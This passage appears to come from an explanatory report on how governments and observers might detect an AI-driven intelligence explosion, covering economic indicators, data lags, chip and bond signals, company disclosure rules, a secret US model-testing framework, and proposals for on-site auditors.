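Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line. He projected that capital's share of income would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and kept that conclusion in the published version (Nordhaus 2021).

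*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether these are good tests for AI forecasts. They are weak for two reasons. First, extrapolating in a straight line will probably give too late a date for a process that is expected to accelerate. Second, the tests measure a different kind of explosion. Robin Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth in Nordhaus's simulation accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up innovation itself, which could happen inside a few companies before capital's share of national income changed.

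The lab has added indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. In July it rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and it saw no decisive evidence. The two rated strong are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both have kept rising as they did before 2020, and neither shows a break that would point to recent AI. They score highly because the lab compares each indicator's latest one-year average with the range it would expect if the indicator had stayed near its 2010 level, a method it chose so that a lasting trend would count as evidence.

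Productivity is harder to interpret. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade, according to Fortune (2026). He warned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. Luck, in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, suspects that the gain may be a passing effect of the business cycle. By his calculation, slower growth in labour inputs explains slightly more than the entire pickup in one broad measure of productivity, which leaves no gain to attribute to technology. In July 2026, Brynjolfsson's lab saw no break in labour productivity, and economists were still arguing about what had happened in 2025.

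### What an old figure costs

US statisticians normally publish their first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends. The middle of the quarter is then two and a half months in the past, and it is five and a half months in the past when the next quarter's estimate appears. On average, the newest GDP figure therefore describes the economy of about four months ago.

If a quantity doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) in *L* months, so a figure that is *L* months old understates it by that factor. For an economy growing at 2 percent a year, a four-month lag causes an error of less than 1 percent. The table shows the error for quantities that grow faster. Its last column represents an annual figure published in March for the previous calendar year, which is on average 15 months old.

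| Doubling time | One month old | Four months old | 15 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 1.12 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 2.5 | 32 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | about 33,000 |

A lag also reduces the time left to act. Suppose a government wants to respond before some quantity, such as the total work AI systems do, reaches 32 times its present level. The five doublings take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, so the quantity reaches that level in a little over 23 months. The government has set an alarm at a lower level, but its figures are four months old.

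| Alarm level | Time from alarm level to danger level | Time left when the figure arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 11.25 months | 7.25 months |
| 4 times | 5.25 months | 1.25 months |
| 8 times | 2.25 months | None: 1.75 months too late |
| 16 times | 0.75 months | None: 3.25 months too late |

The lag uses up about a third of the warning at the first level, three-quarters at the second, and all of it after that. If every doubling had taken 12 months, the alarm at 8 times would have come two years before the danger, and the lag would have used up a sixth of that warning.

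A lower alarm level gives more warning but also more false alarms, because small changes are harder to tell from ordinary variation. Waiting to confirm an alarm shortens the warning. If officials waited three more quarters after the first alarm to be sure, they would act 13 months after the quantity had doubled and almost two months after it had passed the danger level.

### Signals that arrive sooner

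Bond yields are much fresher evidence than GDP because traders set them every day. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, so they demand higher interest rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab classes real interest rates as mild evidence, up from neutral in an earlier version of its tracker. But yields reflect what investors believe, and investors can't see unreleased models either. Government borrowing also raises rates. The lab uses one-year averages to smooth out noise, which makes the daily price data about six months older.

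Companies have to buy chips before they can run more AI on them, so chip purchases can give early notice of growth in computing power, but they reveal little about growth in software. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Someone who watched only chip sales would therefore have seen a slowdown during the period in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

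Electricity statistics have the same limitation and also count every other use of electricity. The lab sees a slight rise in the growth of US electricity generation and nothing unusual in total energy use.

Tests of public models measure capability directly, often within days of a release, but they miss models that companies have not released. US officials have also reportedly told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing what it learns about leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

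Scientific results can quickly reveal an unreleased model, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did. But a single proof shows that AI has reached some level without showing how fast it is improving. Companies also decide which results to announce and when.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking many imperfect indicators in real time, more like a financial trading firm than a traditional technology forecaster. They argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. One of their suggested triggers for rethinking policy is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's measure, which uses a different definition, rose from 1 percent to 26 percent in five months, so a yearly check could easily miss when AI passes the halfway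 mark. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator, and think that outsiders inferring it from indirect signals would do far worse than the companies measuring it themselves.

### What companies have to disclose

No current law requires companies to publish a standard set of figures on how much of their research AI does. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all deal with transparency. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan and colleagues) finds that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify which indicators to report. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) adds that the EU's AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU. That report describes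 a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

Voluntary disclosures vary widely in precision. Anthropic has reported that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Google has said only that it uses AI, to differing degrees, in "almost all work that involves writing code or configuration". That statement would stay true if the amount of work AI did rose tenfold, so observers couldn't use it to detect an acceleration. Toner and colleagues write that companies may also withhold figures to protect trade secrets, or publish only those that attract investors.

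An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let US officials examine leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. But it would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

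The framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Large companies had read it, open-source developers had mostly been left out, and a coalition from the left and the right wanted it published, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", Marcus writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). By early November the administration was refusing to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

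Even officials gain only modestly from 30 days' notice, because companies use new models for research before releasing them. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before release. Officials who see it 30 days early are two months behind instead of three. If capability doubled every month, they would underestimate the company's capability by a factor of 4 instead of 8. The public can't tell whether the framework covers models that a company never intends to release.

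### Proposals for seeing inside

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report standard indicators to officials and independent auditors. The reports would serve three purposes:

- **Judging whether an explosion is likely.** Companies would report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would improve estimates of how quickly returns diminish.
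- **Detecting the start of one.** They would report what share of research contributions comes from AI and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient.
- **Keeping people in control.** They would report how they supervise AI researchers, how they decide to give them more work, and what has gone wrong.

The paper also suggests having outsiders test AI systems before companies use them internally, or placing auditors inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. An on-site auditor could cut the lag from months to days, which no public statistic can do. The proposal has some support within the industry, since Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper.

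Sarma and colleagues put more weight on cooperation between companies, because a company that publishes such figures alone might help its competitors or attract regulators' attention. They suggest voluntary industry commitments or information-sharing agreements that the government helps to arrange.

CSET's participants generally wanted more transparency but disagreed over whether to make it compulsory and what companies should tell the public rather than only the government. Some who had worked in government said companies already shared information willingly in private. A legal duty might give company lawyers more control over what staff say, and a fixed list of indicators could soon be out of date. Toner and colleagues describe a possible compromise in which the government receives detailed figures and the public receives general ones. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers who report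 dangerous but legal activities.

A company that shares information informally can stop whenever it likes, and it would be most tempted to stop when it had pulled far ahead. This weakness matters more as growth speeds up. If reports were required, a missing one would at least be a warning.

### Would any indicator settle the argument?

The workshop's participants tended to expect either rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability or slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other.

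AI models in 2025 struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw a basic limit on the models' intelligence, while people who expected fast progress saw poor software tools that someone would soon fix. The two groups also disagree about what it means when AI automates more tasks. Those who expect fast progress think this will speed up automation of the remaining tasks. Sceptics reply that the automated tasks were the ones that are easy to specify and check, so rapid progress only brings AI to the next obstacle sooner.

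Toner and colleagues arrange research skills on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. Full automation requires AI to set strategy, but there may be little evidence about that skill until shortly before AI acquires it. They suggest instead measuring how long AI takes to climb from one lower rung to the next. This is useful, although a sceptic could still argue that the top rungs are further apart.

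The participants nevertheless agreed that better indicators were worth having. Noticing an explosion that has begun is also easier than forecasting one years ahead. If the time between successive gains in efficiency fell from 12 months to 6 and then 3, with no matching growth in staff or chips, it would be hard to argue that nothing had changed, even if people still disagreed about where it would end. Noticing such a change is the second of Chan and colleagues' three purposes, and it may be the most urgent for policy.

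### If organisations set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect outsiders to see a less abrupt change. They call AI transformative and think its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that how soon the effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

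If they are right, the public would see AI improve quickly at mathematical proofs and coding tests, while hospitals, courts and most firms would take years to change as people rewrote procedures, retrained staff and worked out who was responsible for mistakes. Productivity statistics would then be a reasonable guide to AI's effects on daily life, because those effects would also be slow.

Kokotajlo's argument, like Kapoor's, implies that for a while AI companies would produce striking results while the economy looked ordinary, so ordinary GDP figures can't show which view is correct. The difference would appear first in open-ended work and inside the companies. Toner and colleagues, drawing partly on Kapoor's earlier work, describe the possibility that each round of automation creates new kinds of research work that only people can do. They propose tracking whether this keeps happening. If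 people's role in the research steadily shrank instead, that would count against Kapoor's view, but at present only the companies could know.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience helps even without good indicators. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients through a cyberattack is safer whether or not anyone saw the attack coming.
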